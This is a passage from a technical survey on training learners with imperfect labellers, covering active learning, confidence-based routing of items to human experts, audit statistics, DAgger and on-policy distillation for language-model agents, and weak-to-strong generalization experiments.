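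As it trains, the algorithm narrows down the set of classifiers that could still be the best one. If all of them agree on an image, it needs no label. The other images make up the disagreement region, which shrinks as the set does. The algorithm trains the difference classifier and chooses between the physician and the resident only inside this region. This takes fewer labels than learning where the resident goes wrong across all images.

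Zhang and Chaudhuri show that training a difference classifier in the ordinary way, with both kinds of mistake counted equally, leaves missed differences that bias the labels. The final classifier may then stay worse than the best available one, however much data it gets. They therefore limit missed differences first, and then send the physician as few images as that limit allows.

This saves physician labels if some difference classifier can catch nearly all of the resident's mistakes in the disagreement region while sending only a small part of the region to the physician. A classifier that always predicts a difference would catch every mistake but save no labels. Suppose 20% of images are still in dispute, and the resident's mistakes all fall within a recognisable 5% of all images, such as scans from one type of machine. The physician then supplies roughly a quarter as many labels for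 the main task, plus those needed to train the difference classifier. These additional labels matter less as the accuracy target gets stricter. If even the best classifier makes some errors, halving the permitted extra error roughly quadruples the number of labels needed for the main task but only doubles the number needed to train the difference classifier.

The saving disappears if the resident struggles mainly with borderline images. Late in training, these are the only images the learner is still unsure about, and the physician must label almost all of them. The same could happen in driving if the programmed labeller does badly in the states where the learner remains unsure.

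Random mistakes are also a problem, because they give the difference classifier no pattern to find. *Improved Adaptive Algorithm for Scalable Active Learning with Weak Labeler* (Chen, 2022) removes the need for a good difference classifier and covers weak labels with random errors. A learner trained directly on noisy labels can overcome random errors but not consistent ones, which are the errors a difference classifier handles best. For example, the classifier could learn that the cloned network's "straight ahead" is wrong at the edge of the lane, if the expert labels some of those states.

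### Routing by confidence

Many newer methods use the labeller's confidence to decide which items a person should see. In *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025), a model labels a whole dataset and gives an uncertainty score for each label. Experts label a random sample, and the method uses it to estimate how many errors would remain at each possible uncertainty cut-off. It adds a margin for chance, picks a cut-off, and sends every item above it to the experts. This guarantees, with 95% probability, that no more than a chosen share of the finished dataset is wrong.

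Candès and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and a limit of 5%. The last column gives the error rate that 95% of 1,000 trials did not exceed.

| Task | Error with GPT-4o alone | Expert labels saved | Error in the finished dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 13.8% | 4.1% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28.1% | 4.6% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18.1% | 3.8% |

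A simpler rule that accepted every answer with a stated uncertainty below 10% would have saved 62.5% of the labels on global warming but left 10.1% of the dataset mislabelled.

The 5% limit covers the whole dataset, including the experts' labels. For political bias, GPT-4o supplied only about 14% of the labels, so an overall error of 4.1% means perhaps a quarter of its accepted labels were wrong in the worse trials. If a learner trained on such data, the average δ would look small, but δ could be very high in states where the model was confidently wrong.

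A model's confidence in a label is not always a good guide to whether the label is right. In *Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026), labels given a confidence of at least 0.9 reached the target accuracy of 85% on only six of 14 tasks. Their accuracy ranged from 97.5% for figurative language to 61.1% for predicting toxicity. *ACT as Human* (2025) instead uses a separate critic model, similar to a difference classifier, to estimate how likely each machine label is to be wrong. It then uses these estimates to choose items for human review within a fixed budget.

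*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) places a slower reasoning model between the fast model and the person. On a set of mathematics problems, the method cut the cost of labelling by 78.5%, with an average error of 4.0%. But the benchmark's own answers stood in for human labels, and each was counted as 32,768 tokens of model output, so the saving is weak evidence of what would be saved with real people. *The Differential Reasoning Router* (2026), which describes a system in use at an e-commerce business, also treats human review as correct, though it acknowledges that reviewers can be inconsistent.

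HyPAC's guarantee assumes that the items used to set the cut-offs are representative of the items HyPAC labels later. In DAgger they may not be, because every retrained learner reaches different states. The method of Candès and colleagues treats the dataset as fixed, so it could still give a guarantee for the states collected in one round, but it would need a new random sample for each round.

*Conformal Annotation with Randomized Expert Review* (Zhang, Huang and Jin, 2026) presents CARED, a method designed for changing data. CARED labels cells on microscope slides, where the mix of cells changes as a pathologist moves across the tissue. A model lists the plausible types for each cell, and CARED accepts the label without review if the list contains at most one type. Experts also check a random 10% of every batch. If the right type is missing from too many of the lists, CARED makes later lists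 longer and accepts fewer labels. In the long run, this keeps the error at or below a chosen level, here 10%, even if the batches and the model keep changing. CARED accepted the labels of up to 70% of cells without review. The main experiments used measurements of gene activity in place of a pathologist's answers.

CARED's guarantee also measures error as a share of all unreviewed cells, including those it leaves for a pathologist to settle later. If CARED accepts labels for half of these cells, up to 20% of the accepted labels could be wrong. The guarantee limits only the long-run average, so the error rate can be high for a while after a sudden change. The pancreas slide had 206 batches in which to recover, but the kart and Mario experiments with DAgger ran for only 20 rounds.

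### An audit of 150 states

A simpler check can show whether a labeller is good enough to use at all. Engineers draw 150 states at random from those the learner visits and ask the target expert what to do in each, without revealing the labeller's answer. Suppose the two agree every time. If the true label error is δ, the probability of this result is (1 − δ)^150. Setting it to 5% gives

(1 − δ)^150 = 0.05, so δ = 1 − 0.05^(1/150) ≈ 0.0198

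The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that δ is below about 2%. If δ were higher, 150 agreements in a row would happen less than one time in 20. For n agreements in a row, the limit is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and that of 1 − δ is close to −δ. One disagreement among the 150 would raise the limit to about 3.1%.

The calculation requires independently sampled states. Neighbouring states in an episode are nearly identical, so 150 states from one short drive could amount to little more than a single test of the labeller. Sampling one random state from each of 150 separate episodes avoids this problem.

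In a system like LEAQI, the audit can focus on the labels that nobody has checked. If the heuristic supplies 60% of the labels, and a random sample of 150 of those all match the expert's, then the heuristic's error rate is below about 2%, and δ over all the labels is below about 0.6 × 2% = 1.2%.

People don't always give the same answer to the same question, so even a perfect labeller might not agree with the expert 150 times. The engineers should therefore ask the expert about some of the states twice.

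### Why one audit is not enough

An audit applies only to the learner whose states it sampled. Suppose an early learner always crashes before the first roundabout, so all 150 audited states come from the road before it, and the labeller passes. After two more rounds of training, the learner gets through the roundabout and onto a motorway, where the labeller has always been poor. If the learner now spends 10% of its time there and the rest as before, δ could be as high as 0.9 × 2% + 10%, or nearly 12%, even though the labeller hasn't changed.

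The engineers therefore need a new sample after each round to check whether the labels are still good. They need one after the last round in any case, because the limit on the learner's cost depends on δ in the final learner's states. Repeating the audit also requires more states per audit. If each of ten audits has 95% confidence, the chance that at least one gives too low a limit can reach about 40%. To be 95% confident about all ten together, the engineers could run each at 99.5%, which takes about 265 agreements per audit instead of 150 for the same 2% limit.

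Even a new audit of 150 random states would probably miss a labelling mistake that sends the car over a cliff in one state in 1,000. The chance of missing it is 86%. Engineers would need to check about 3,000 states for a 95% chance of finding one such mistake. A learner that copied the labeller and made 100 decisions per episode would meet such a state about once every ten episodes.

If the engineers can say in advance where a mistake would be serious, they can sample those states separately. Pedestrians might be nearby in 1% of a car's states, so a general audit of 150 states would include only one or two with pedestrians. An audit of 150 states with pedestrians nearby would put an upper bound of 2% on δ in those states. CARED similarly controls the error for each type of cell, but it has little data on rare types. Endocrine cells make up 2% of the pancreas slide, so a batch of about 500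 cells has about ten, and the random 10% check includes one of them on average. Neither approach helps with a serious mistake in a kind of state that nobody listed.

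## Language models labelled by stronger models on their own text

For a language model, the state is all the text so far, including the question, the model's own output and any tool results. The action is the next token (a word or part of a word). For an agent that uses tools, it can also be a whole turn, such as a command to open a file. A model that writes a 2,000-token solution to a maths problem makes 2,000 decisions, each dependent on the ones before it. A half-finished solution with a mistake in its third line is the equivalent of a car a metre off-centre.

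A stronger model provides the labels in most of these experiments, and none of them uses human labels. Researchers judge the result by whether the final answer is correct or the program passes its tests. The experiments therefore don't measure label error, δ, against a human target expert, but several measure how often the labeller can still reach a correct answer from the learner's text.

### Scoring the learner's text or writing the next step

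In on-policy distillation, the learner writes a complete answer, and the labeller then gives its own probabilities for the next token at every position in that answer. Training moves the learner's probabilities towards the labeller's. Ai, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory Learnability for Offline On-Policy Distillation with Imperfect Teachers*, write the loss as

L = E[ Σ_t KL( π_learner(· | s_t) ‖ π_labeller(· | s_t) ) ]

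Here s_t is the problem plus everything the learner wrote before token t, and E averages over problems and answers. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two sets of probabilities are:

KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log( p(a) / q(a) )

The loss is zero when p and q are identical. This version is called reverse KL because the learner's probabilities come first and are used as the weights. The loss is high if the learner often writes tokens to which the labeller assigns low probability.

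Suppose the learner has just written that 17 × 6 is 92. It gives "So" a probability of 90% as the next word and "Wait" 10%, while the labeller gives them 60% and 40%. Training often rewards only the token the learner wrote, and the reward is the logarithm of the ratio of the labeller's probability to the learner's. The reward is log(0.6/0.9) = −0.41 for "So" and log(0.4/0.1) = 1.39 for "Wait", so the learner becomes more likely to stop and check. But if the labeller had given "So" a probability of 95%, its reward would have been +0.05, and training would have made the learner slightly more likely to build on its mistake.

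DAgger requires only the text that the labeller writes for the learner to copy, so the labeller can be a commercial model that doesn't provide its token probabilities. Unlike DAgger, on-policy distillation doesn't show the learner how to continue after correcting a mistake. If the learner wrote "So" where the labeller would have written "Wait", the labeller then scores whatever the learner wrote after "So". This trains the learner to write "Wait", but gives it no example of the corrected multiplication that should follow.

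### DAgger for agents that repair software

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* applies DAgger to agents that fix bugs in real code. The agent gets a description of a fault and a copy of the code, and has up to 100 turns to search files, edit them and submit a repair. The learners were Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the labeller was a Qwen3 coding model with 30 billion parameters.

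A random draw at every turn decided whether the labeller or the learner acted. The labeller took every turn in the first of the five rounds, 80% in the second and 60% in the others. The labeller wrote the turn the learner trained on, whichever of them acted. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs with tests to check each fix.

| Training | 4B learner | 8B learner |
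|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Reinforcement learning | 11.6% | 8.2% |
| Cloning the labeller's successful runs | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 26.2% |
| Learner starts, labeller finishes | 24.5% | 27.3% |
| DAgger, mixed turn by turn | 27.3% | 29.8% |

DAgger led on-policy distillation by 3.9 points for the smaller learner and 3.6 for the larger, or about 18 and 17 of the 466 tasks that would run. On 100 tasks held back from the training collection, it led by one task for the smaller learner and three for the larger. These differences are small, but all four favour DAgger. Reinforcement learning used a much smaller set of tasks, so its low scores can't be fairly compared with those of the other two methods.

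The percentages are an unreliable guide to how well the agents repair software in general. Epoch AI, a research organisation, rated the benchmark "Flawed" in *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026). OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% had tests that reject correct repairs. It also found that leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. Comparisons within a study are safer, because every learner faces the same faulty tests. Scores for the same model can also vary between studies. One 32-billion-parameter model scored 40.2% in its developers' report and 36.4% when another team tested it, a gap as large as DAgger's lead here.

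The labeller attempted each of the 2,338 training tasks once, and the cloning data kept only the 684 attempts (29%) that passed the tests. DAgger's data included every run that ended with a valid submission, whether or not the repair worked, so many of its labels probably came from failed runs. The learner trained with DAgger still did better than the one that copied only successes, so a labeller that fails most tasks can evidently still supply many useful steps.

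It is less clear that the improvement came from labelling the learner's own mistakes. Even in the last three rounds, the learner took each turn with probability 0.4, so the chance that it took five in a row from any given point was only about 1%, whereas in use it takes every turn. The bound by Ross and colleagues on the difference between these mixed runs and the learner working alone is uninformative when the labeller takes 60% of the turns. Some of the benefit may instead have come from the labeller keeping the runs on track. After 3,000 training examples, the DAgger learner solved 20% of a 100-task subset and the distilled learner solved 13%. The paper attributes this difference to early learners getting stuck when they work alone.

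The paper also measured the reverse KL between learner and labeller on 100 runs in which the 4B learner acted alone. With cloning, it fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued, which is a sign of covariate shift. With DAgger, it stayed close to 0.10. But reverse KL is a form of imitation error, ε, so a low value does not show that the labeller is right.

### Handing over partway through

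*Imitation Learning for Multi-Turn LM Agents via On-Policy Expert Corrections* (Lauffer, Deng and colleagues, 2025) uses a single handover instead of mixing turns. The learner starts a repair, and at a random point in the first 30 turns the stronger model takes over and finishes it. The stronger model gets the history in its own format, with no hint that another model wrote it. In one run, the learner spent 29 turns failing to find the bug, and the stronger model then found and fixed it.

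The method trains only on the stronger model's turns, and only if the final repair passes all the tests. This filter removes many bad labels, but it also removes every state from which the stronger model failed to recover. Ross and Bagnell's AggreVaTe hands over control in a similar way, but it records how good the outcome was, whereas in this method the learner copies the stronger model's actions.

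In the larger experiment, Claude 3.7 Sonnet took over runs started by a 32-billion-parameter learner, which initially solved 31.2% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Training the learner on 961 handover runs and 961 complete runs by Claude raised its score to 39.0%. Training on complete runs alone raised it to 34.4% with 2,000 runs and 36.0% with 3,000. The best mixture, 961 handover runs and 2,000 complete runs, raised it to 40.0%.

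Two further experiments show how easily a learner can pick up bad behaviour from such data, because a run that passes the tests can still contain steps not worth copying. When Lauffer and colleagues also trained the 32B learner on its own turns from the successful runs, it lost almost all of its improvement and scored 31.8%. In a smaller experiment, a 32B model took over from a 7B learner, and about 8% of the successful runs contained long repetitions, such as reading one piece of a file after another. The learner's score on SWE-bench Lite, a related set of programming faults, rose from 13.3% to 17% when those runs were removed from the training data, but fell to 11% when they were left in.

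Lauffer and colleagues also tracked how far cloned learners drifted from Claude. They converted the history at each turn into a list of numbers representing its content, and measured the distance between the learners' histories and Claude's. The distance dipped slightly until about turn 10, rose sharply until turn 30, and then kept rising. It reflects differences in style and approach as well as mistakes, and was measured on only ten tasks. Still, it means a labeller that takes over late has to continue a history quite unlike its own.

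After handovers from the learner, Claude completed 62.3% of 2,308 tasks that language models were known to be able to solve, while the learner alone completed 36%. Claude therefore rescued many runs, but there is no figure for how many it would have completed from the start, so the effect of the learner's history is unknown. Experiments on maths problems measure this effect directly.

### Solving a problem and continuing someone else's solution

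In *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared how well a labeller solves problems from scratch with how well it finishes a learner's partial solutions. The labeller was a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and the learner a 1.7-billion-parameter one. They cut the learner's solutions at 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of their length and had the labeller continue from each cut without editing the earlier text. Across eight sets of maths problems, the labeller's accuracy was 57.8% when it started from scratch and 53.7% when it continued the learner's solutions.

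A loss of four points is modest, given that the learner's own accuracy was only 22.5%. The labeller recovered from many of the learner's mistakes, but the average covers all partial solutions, including many without mistakes. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) separates the learner's successful attempts from its failures, and finds that on the failures, the labeller's accuracy drops markedly as it is given more of the learner's text to continue. In *O²PD* (2026), which used Qwen3 models of the same sizes on a single set of problems, the labeller scored 85.8% alone and also got worse the more of the learner's text it had to continue.

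A harder problem could produce both a worse partial solution and a worse continuation. *Adaptive Supervised Anchoring for On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) controls for this by corrupting the text while keeping the problem and the correct solution the same. The labeller's accuracy still depended on the quality of the text before it, and the same relationship appeared in text the learner had actually written.

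The content of the text may matter more than its length. *Know When to Stop, Where to Restart* (2026) studies agents that work over many turns and tracks the probability that the labeller gives to the learner's actions. That probability drops when the learner takes a wrong action, not after a fixed number of turns.

Well-written text can also be unfamiliar to a labeller. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) varied which model wrote the earlier steps while keeping the same 8B labeller and 4B learner. The learner did best when the labeller's own model wrote those steps, and worse when a larger or stronger model did. The paper takes this as evidence that a labeller is reliable only on text it might have written. The evidence is indirect, because the test measured the learner's final performance. The learner could also have done worse because a stronger model's steps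 led to states that it would never reach itself. If the paper's explanation is right, an audit on well-written text could miss a weakness, as an audit on the labeller's own text would.

### Correcting a mistake or carrying on from it

A language model learns to continue text to fit what came before, which can conflict with giving the right answer when the text contains a mistake. *Trajectory-Refined Distillation* (2026) describes the labeller's probabilities after a mistake as a mixture of continuations that follow from it and continuations that correct it. In the multiplication example, these start with "So" and "Wait". The label depends on how much probability the labeller gives to each, and a labeller that would never have written 92 itself may still give most of the probability to "So".

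*Correcting or Continuing?* (2026) trained an already capable learner only on problems that the learner was getting wrong. The reverse KL fell during training, as it should, which means the learner agreed more with its labeller, but its accuracy on new maths problems also fell.

The paper attributes the problem to the labeller's tendency to continue errors, but in its follow-up test, training directly on correct reference solutions did not solve the problem either. Training only on failures, without any initial demonstrations, may therefore have been part of the cause. Most of the other experiments use a wider range of problems, and their learners do improve.

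One response is to discard labels after the point where they become unreliable. *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* trains on the whole answer if the learner succeeded, but only on its beginning if the learner failed. This avoids many bad labels, but it teaches the learner little about how to recover once it is well off course, which DAgger was meant to teach.

### Training the labeller on the learner's mistakes

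Ma and colleagues instead trained the labeller to recover from the learner's mistakes. They gave it partial solutions by the original learner and used reinforcement learning to reward it when its continuation ended in the right answer. For comparison, they trained another copy of the labeller with the same kind of reward, but had it solve problems from the start. The last column gives a learner's accuracy after ordinary on-policy distillation from each labeller.

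| Labeller | Solving from the start | Continuing the learner's text | Learner after distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 57.8% | 53.7% | 40.0% |
| Trained on whole problems | 61.6% | 54.2% | 39.4% |
| Trained on partial solutions | 60.2% | 56.7% | 41.3% |

Training on whole problems made the labeller 3.8 points better at solving them but only 0.5 points better at continuing the learner's text, and its learner did not improve. The labeller trained on partial solutions was slightly worse at solving whole problems but produced the best learner. Choosing between these labellers by their ordinary test scores would have meant picking the one with the worst learner, although the differences between the learners are small.

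The prepared labeller also helped a smaller learner whose mistakes it had never seen. *Meet Students Where They Are* (2026) proposes the same kind of preparation and likewise concludes that a labeller cannot be judged by its problem-solving ability alone.

Letting the labeller write some of the text had a larger effect than preparing it on partial solutions. In this version, the labeller briefly took over when its most likely next word signalled second thoughts and the learner's five most likely words included nothing similar. This raised the learner's accuracy by 5 to 6 points with each of the three labellers, and to 47.7% with the prepared labeller. Preparing the labeller on partial solutions instead of whole problems added about 2 points, with or without these takeovers.

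### Labels for problems the labeller cannot solve

Some problems are too hard for the labeller even without the learner's mistakes. Ai and colleagues tested whether its labels on those problems are still worth using. They used an offline form of distillation, which collects the learner's answers and the labeller's probabilities once and reuses them throughout training, so any bad labels are reused too.

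An 8B labeller attempted each maths problem once. A 4B learner then trained on labels for all the problems, with different weights for problems the labeller had failed. The scores are averages over three maths competitions.

| Weight on problems the labeller failed | Learner's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Same as the others | 55.0% |
| Zero | 55.5% |
| The same reduced weight for all | 56.4% |
| A reduced weight set for each answer | 57.1% |

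To set the individual weights, Ai and colleagues trained a copy of the learner only on problems the labeller had solved. They then checked whether this training made each of the learner's stored answers to the failed problems more or less likely. Answers that became more likely got a weight of up to 0.35, and the others got as little as 0.15.

The differences are small and the three competitions contain few problems, so the exact order of the methods is uncertain. But keeping some of these labels worked at least as well as discarding them all. One reason is that the labeller's failure on a problem is weak evidence that any single label is wrong. A model that goes wrong near the end of a long proof can still give good probabilities for the first steps, and the learner's answer may avoid the mistake that made the labeller fail. Ai and colleagues did not check the labels themselves, so the experiment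 does not show what share of them was wrong.

### Letting the labeller show what comes next

*Learning from Teacher Continuations at Student States* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an unfinished study, combines a handover with repeated rounds. In each round, the current learner begins a task, the labeller continues it for a short stretch, and the learner trains on that continuation. The next round starts from the updated learner's text. Lauffer and colleagues, by contrast, collected their handovers from a fixed learner.

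They tested the method in five text-based environments with a 1.7B learner and a 32B labeller. The learner acted for 5 or 10 turns, then the labeller acted for up to 5 more. The main experiments kept every continuation, whether or not it led to success. The table gives success rates.

| Environment | Learner before training | Labeller alone | On-policy distillation | Continuations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
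| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 19.4% | 52.1% | 22.3% | 40.0% |
| ScienceWorld (school experiments) | 0.1% | 15.6% | 0.0% | 7.5% |
| TextCraft (crafting recipes) | 23.0% | 85.5% | 29.5% | 55.3% |
| BabyAI (simple instructions) | 38.3% | 83.3% | 43.1% | 67.5% |
| SearchQA (search questions) | 30.5% | 55.1% | 29.6% | 39.1% |

The most informative case is ScienceWorld, where the learner almost never succeeded, so its own runs contained few good actions for distillation to reinforce. The labeller failed in five runs out of six, but training on its short continuations still raised the learner's success rate to 7.5%. The learner's success rate remained well below its labeller's in every environment.

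Other ways of adapting distillation to long tasks closed much of the gap in some environments. One reached 37.1% in ALFWorld and another 67.8% in BabyAI, but none exceeded 1% in ScienceWorld.

Because the method needs only text, Wang and colleagues could also use GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial OpenAI model, as the labeller in ScienceWorld. For the first two passes through the training tasks, a learner that copied a fixed set of GPT-5.4-mini's recordings did better than one that received fresh continuations. The first learner then stopped improving, while the second kept improving and finished 13% ahead after five passes. DAgger's designers would expect this pattern if the learner's mistakes change as it improves.

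### Giving the labeller a cleaner view

A labeller can also avoid some of the learner's mistakes by not reading them. Suppose a user asks how long a tank takes to fill and mentions only in a later message that the tank leaks. The model may already have answered "six hours", and that earlier answer stays in the conversation and can influence the final answer.

Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answers*, used two copies of the same 8B model. The learner received a maths problem in pieces over several messages, with its own premature replies in between. The labeller, a frozen copy, received the whole problem in one message. Once the learner had all the information, it wrote a final answer, and the labeller scored each token of that answer as if it had followed the single message.

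Before training, the model solved 90.2% of the problems when it got them whole and 65.9% when it got them in pieces. Training raised its score on problems given in pieces to 82.5% and left its score on whole problems unchanged. The same training also raised average performance on requests given in pieces from 36.9 to 49.8 across five other kinds of task, including programming and database queries.

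Here the labeller's advantage is a better presentation of facts the learner also has. The learner can therefore reproduce the labeller's behaviour, unlike the learner in the corridor, whose labeller could see a goal hidden from the learner.

In a separate test, Lin and colleagues added a wrong solution to fully stated maths problems and presented it as the model's own earlier reply. The untrained model's accuracy fell from 90.2% to 33.0%. A labeller that read such a history would presumably have been misled too. After training with the clean labeller, the learner still solved 89.3% of the problems.

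A more capable labeller did no better than a frozen copy of the learner. On maths problems given in pieces, the learner reached 82.5% with labels from its own frozen copy, 69.9% with a 14B labeller and 67.9% with a 4B one. Lin and colleagues suggest that a different model's labels may fit the learner less well.

The method has two limits as a general remedy. The labeller still reads the learner's final answer while scoring it, so a wrong step in that answer can mislead the labeller. Someone also has to provide a clean version of the task, which is easy when researchers have cut a complete problem into pieces. But an agent that has spent 40 turns editing the wrong files has changed the code, and a cleaner description of the task will not undo those edits.

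### Use in released models

On-policy distillation is used beyond research prototypes. Wang and colleagues call it a promising method for the later stages of training and cite the technical reports on two released model families, Alibaba's Qwen3 (2025) and Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash (2026). The citation alone does not show which models in each family were trained this way, which model labelled their text, or how much the method contributed to their ability.

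A released model's benchmark scores do not show how reliable its labeller was on the learner's own text. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues, the learner's accuracy rose from 22.5% to 40.0% even though the original labeller lost four points when it continued the learner's text. To detect such a loss, a developer would have to run the labeller on the same problems both from the start and from the learner's partial answers, and repeat the comparison as the learner changes.

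## Language models trained on labels from weaker supervisors

People who supervise a system more capable than themselves cannot ask a stronger model for labels. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI imitated this situation by training a large language model on labels from a much smaller one. The larger model was usually more accurate than its labeller, an effect they named weak-to-strong generalization.

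This is plausible because the larger model has already learned a great deal from its pretraining text. A model that can write complicated code, for example, can probably also tell whether code follows the user's instructions. Labels for such a task only have to indicate which of its existing abilities the model should use, and labels with many mistakes may be enough for that.

### Performance gap recovered

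The experiment compares three accuracies on the same test. The labeller is a small model trained on correct labels. The learner is a large model trained on the labeller's answers to new examples. The ceiling is another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels. Performance gap recovered, or PGR, is the share of the distance from labeller to ceiling that the learner covers:

PGR = (learner − labeller) / (ceiling − labeller)

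In one image-recognition test, the labeller was AlexNet, an early image classifier, which named 56.6% of images correctly. A learner built on a newer network reached 60.7% with AlexNet's labels and 63.7% with correct ones, so its PGR was 4.1/7.1, or about 58%. A learner built on a stronger network reached 64.2% with AlexNet's labels and 74.9% with correct ones. Its PGR was only 42%, despite its higher accuracy, because it had more to gain from correct labels.

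A PGR of 0 means the learner is no better than its labeller, and a negative PGR means it is worse. Researchers can calculate PGR only on tasks where they have the correct labels, so they cannot use it directly on tasks that nobody can check.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. Their results varied a lot by task.

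| Task | PGR with ordinary training | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no language questions | Above 20% even with very weak labellers, and often above 50% for the largest learners | A confidence term raised the median from about 25% to nearly 80% for the smallest labeller and largest learner |
| Best first move in chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest labellers, and up to about 40% or more when labeller and learner were close in size | Training a series of models of increasing size |
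| Which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred | Usually about 10%, and almost never above 20% | Extra training on the conversations without the ratings added 10 to 20 points |

The confidence term rewards the learner for confident predictions, even when they contradict the labels. The term made results slightly worse when the learner was not much larger than the labeller, probably because reinforcing a learner's confidence helps only if its predictions are already right fairly often.

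For chess, the smallest model labelled positions for a somewhat larger one, which then labelled positions for an even larger one. This series of small steps helped in chess, but it helped much less on the language questions and not at all on the ChatGPT replies.

The low score on ChatGPT replies is the most worrying of the three because developers use models trained on that task to judge the behaviour of other models. Burns and colleagues suggest that pretraining may not give a model a clear concept of which replies people prefer. They conclude that training on human feedback might work poorly for systems more capable than people unless methods improve.

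### Random errors and predictable errors

Two labellers with the same error rate can produce very different learners. Suppose each gets 20% of a set of yes-or-no questions wrong. If the mistakes are random, about four in five labels are right for every kind of question, so the correct answers fit the labels best, and a learner with enough data could be right every time. If the labeller instead gets the longest 20% of questions wrong, a learner can fit the labels perfectly by giving the wrong answer to every long question, and it then scores 80%, the same as its labeller.

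Burns and colleagues tested this with simple classifiers on science questions. When the learner had all the features the labeller used, it could reproduce the labeller's mistakes and hardly improved on the labeller. When they replaced those mistakes with the same number of random ones, the learner became much more accurate than its labels. They then added random errors to labels from a classifier that the learner could reproduce. The learner's accuracy came close to that of the classifier without the added errors, so training had removed the random mistakes and kept the predictable ones.

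In an extreme version, they added to every question a sentence that gave the labeller's answer as somebody's opinion, so the learner could match the labels without working out the answer. The average PGR fell from about 20% to 0.2% with ordinary training, and from about 80% to 4.6% with the confidence term.

Mistakes made by a real small model fall somewhere in between. One sign that learners copy some of them is that a learner agrees with its labeller more often than the labeller is right. If a labeller is right on 70% of questions, a learner that was always right would agree with it on exactly 70%. If they agree on 80%, they must share mistakes on at least 10%. Burns and colleagues often found agreement well above the labeller's accuracy. On the language questions, stopping training at the best moment would have raised PGR by about 15 points, but they could find that moment only by using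 the correct labels. After that moment, the learner was mostly picking up its labeller's errors.

Larger learners copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones. Burns and colleagues warn against relying on this trend when people provide the labels. Pretraining on human writing may make a very capable model good at predicting what people will say, including their mistakes, whereas none of the models in the experiment had been pretrained to predict a smaller model's answers.

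The learner kept the right concept even after copying the errors. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a simple classifier to predict answers from the large model's internal activations. Its accuracy averaged 72% on the original model and 78% on a model that had first trained on the weak labels. Training the full model on correct labels reached 82%. The weak labels had evidently made the right answers easier to extract, even though the learner's own output was less accurate. A project with some trusted labels might therefore do better by using them after the weak ones than by relying on the weak ones alone.

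### What the learner can represent

Several theories explain how a learner filters out its labeller's errors. According to *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026), earlier theories give the learner more capacity than the labeller, stronger limits on how closely it fits the labels, or an early end to training. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression*, show that, in theory, a learner's error can fall with more data at the best possible rate even when its labeller's error does not fall.

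Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give a simple formula for linear learners that find the closest fit to the labels within their class:

learner's squared error = A + the part of the labeller's error that the learner can represent

Here A is the error that the learner would have even with perfect labels. In their example, the labellers' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the learner's is 3 in one and 6 in the other. Those numbers would result if A were 2 and the labeller's error had one part of size 4 and another of size 1. A learner that can represent only the small part would then have an error of 2 + 1 = 3, while one that can represent only the large part would have an error of 2 + 4 = 6, more than its labeller's 5.

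Choosing the most accurate of several labellers can therefore be a mistake. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data is not always enough to make the choice. They construct two situations with identical inputs and weak labels, but the learner should give more weight to labeller 1 in the first and to labeller 2 in the second. The learner needs some correct labels to tell the two situations apart. The proofs cover learners whose output depends linearly on the labels, which excludes ordinary fine-tuning of a large network.

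A learner trained from scratch would copy the cloned network's label, "straight ahead", at the edge of the lane. A learner that already had a concept of keeping to a lane might link the good labels from the centre to that concept and apply it at the edge too, but every label from the edge would train it to go straight ahead instead.

### Taking the task from the weak labels and the answers from the strong model

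The confidence term reduces the influence of bad labels on the strong model during training. Another approach is to have the strong model rewrite the labels before training. Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization* by teaching GPT-3.5 to talk like a pirate, using labels from a weaker model, Falcon 7B. Falcon answered in the right style but got facts wrong. Asked who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*, it named John Wayne instead of Paul Newman.

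Ordinary training on these answers taught GPT-3.5 the style but also made it less useful. The original model could list words that rhyme with "instruct", but the trained model gave a pirate-style promise to help and no rhymes.

In the alternative method, GPT-3.5 reads several of Falcon's answers as examples, answers a further question itself, and then trains on its own rewritten answers. In one case, it picked up the pirate style from the examples but named Paul Newman.

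Somerstep and colleagues prove, in a simplified linear model, why the choice matters. Let b_L be the labeller's consistent error and b_S the original strong model's error on the new task, which here comes mostly from not talking like a pirate. Training on the weak labels with a pull of strength η towards the original model leaves an expected squared error of at least

(1/(1 + η))² b_L² + (η/(1 + η))² b_S²

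All of the labeller's error remains when η = 0, and a quarter of each squared error remains when η = 1. No value of η removes both errors, however much data there is. Rewriting can avoid this limit because it uses the labeller's answers only to identify the task.

The proof assumes that the strong model has already learned the right concept and that the weak model's answers are stronger evidence for that concept than for any other. A consistent flaw in those answers could violate the second assumption. If all of Falcon's answers had also flattered the user, GPT-3.5 could reasonably have inferred that flattery was part of the task.

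### What later work has changed

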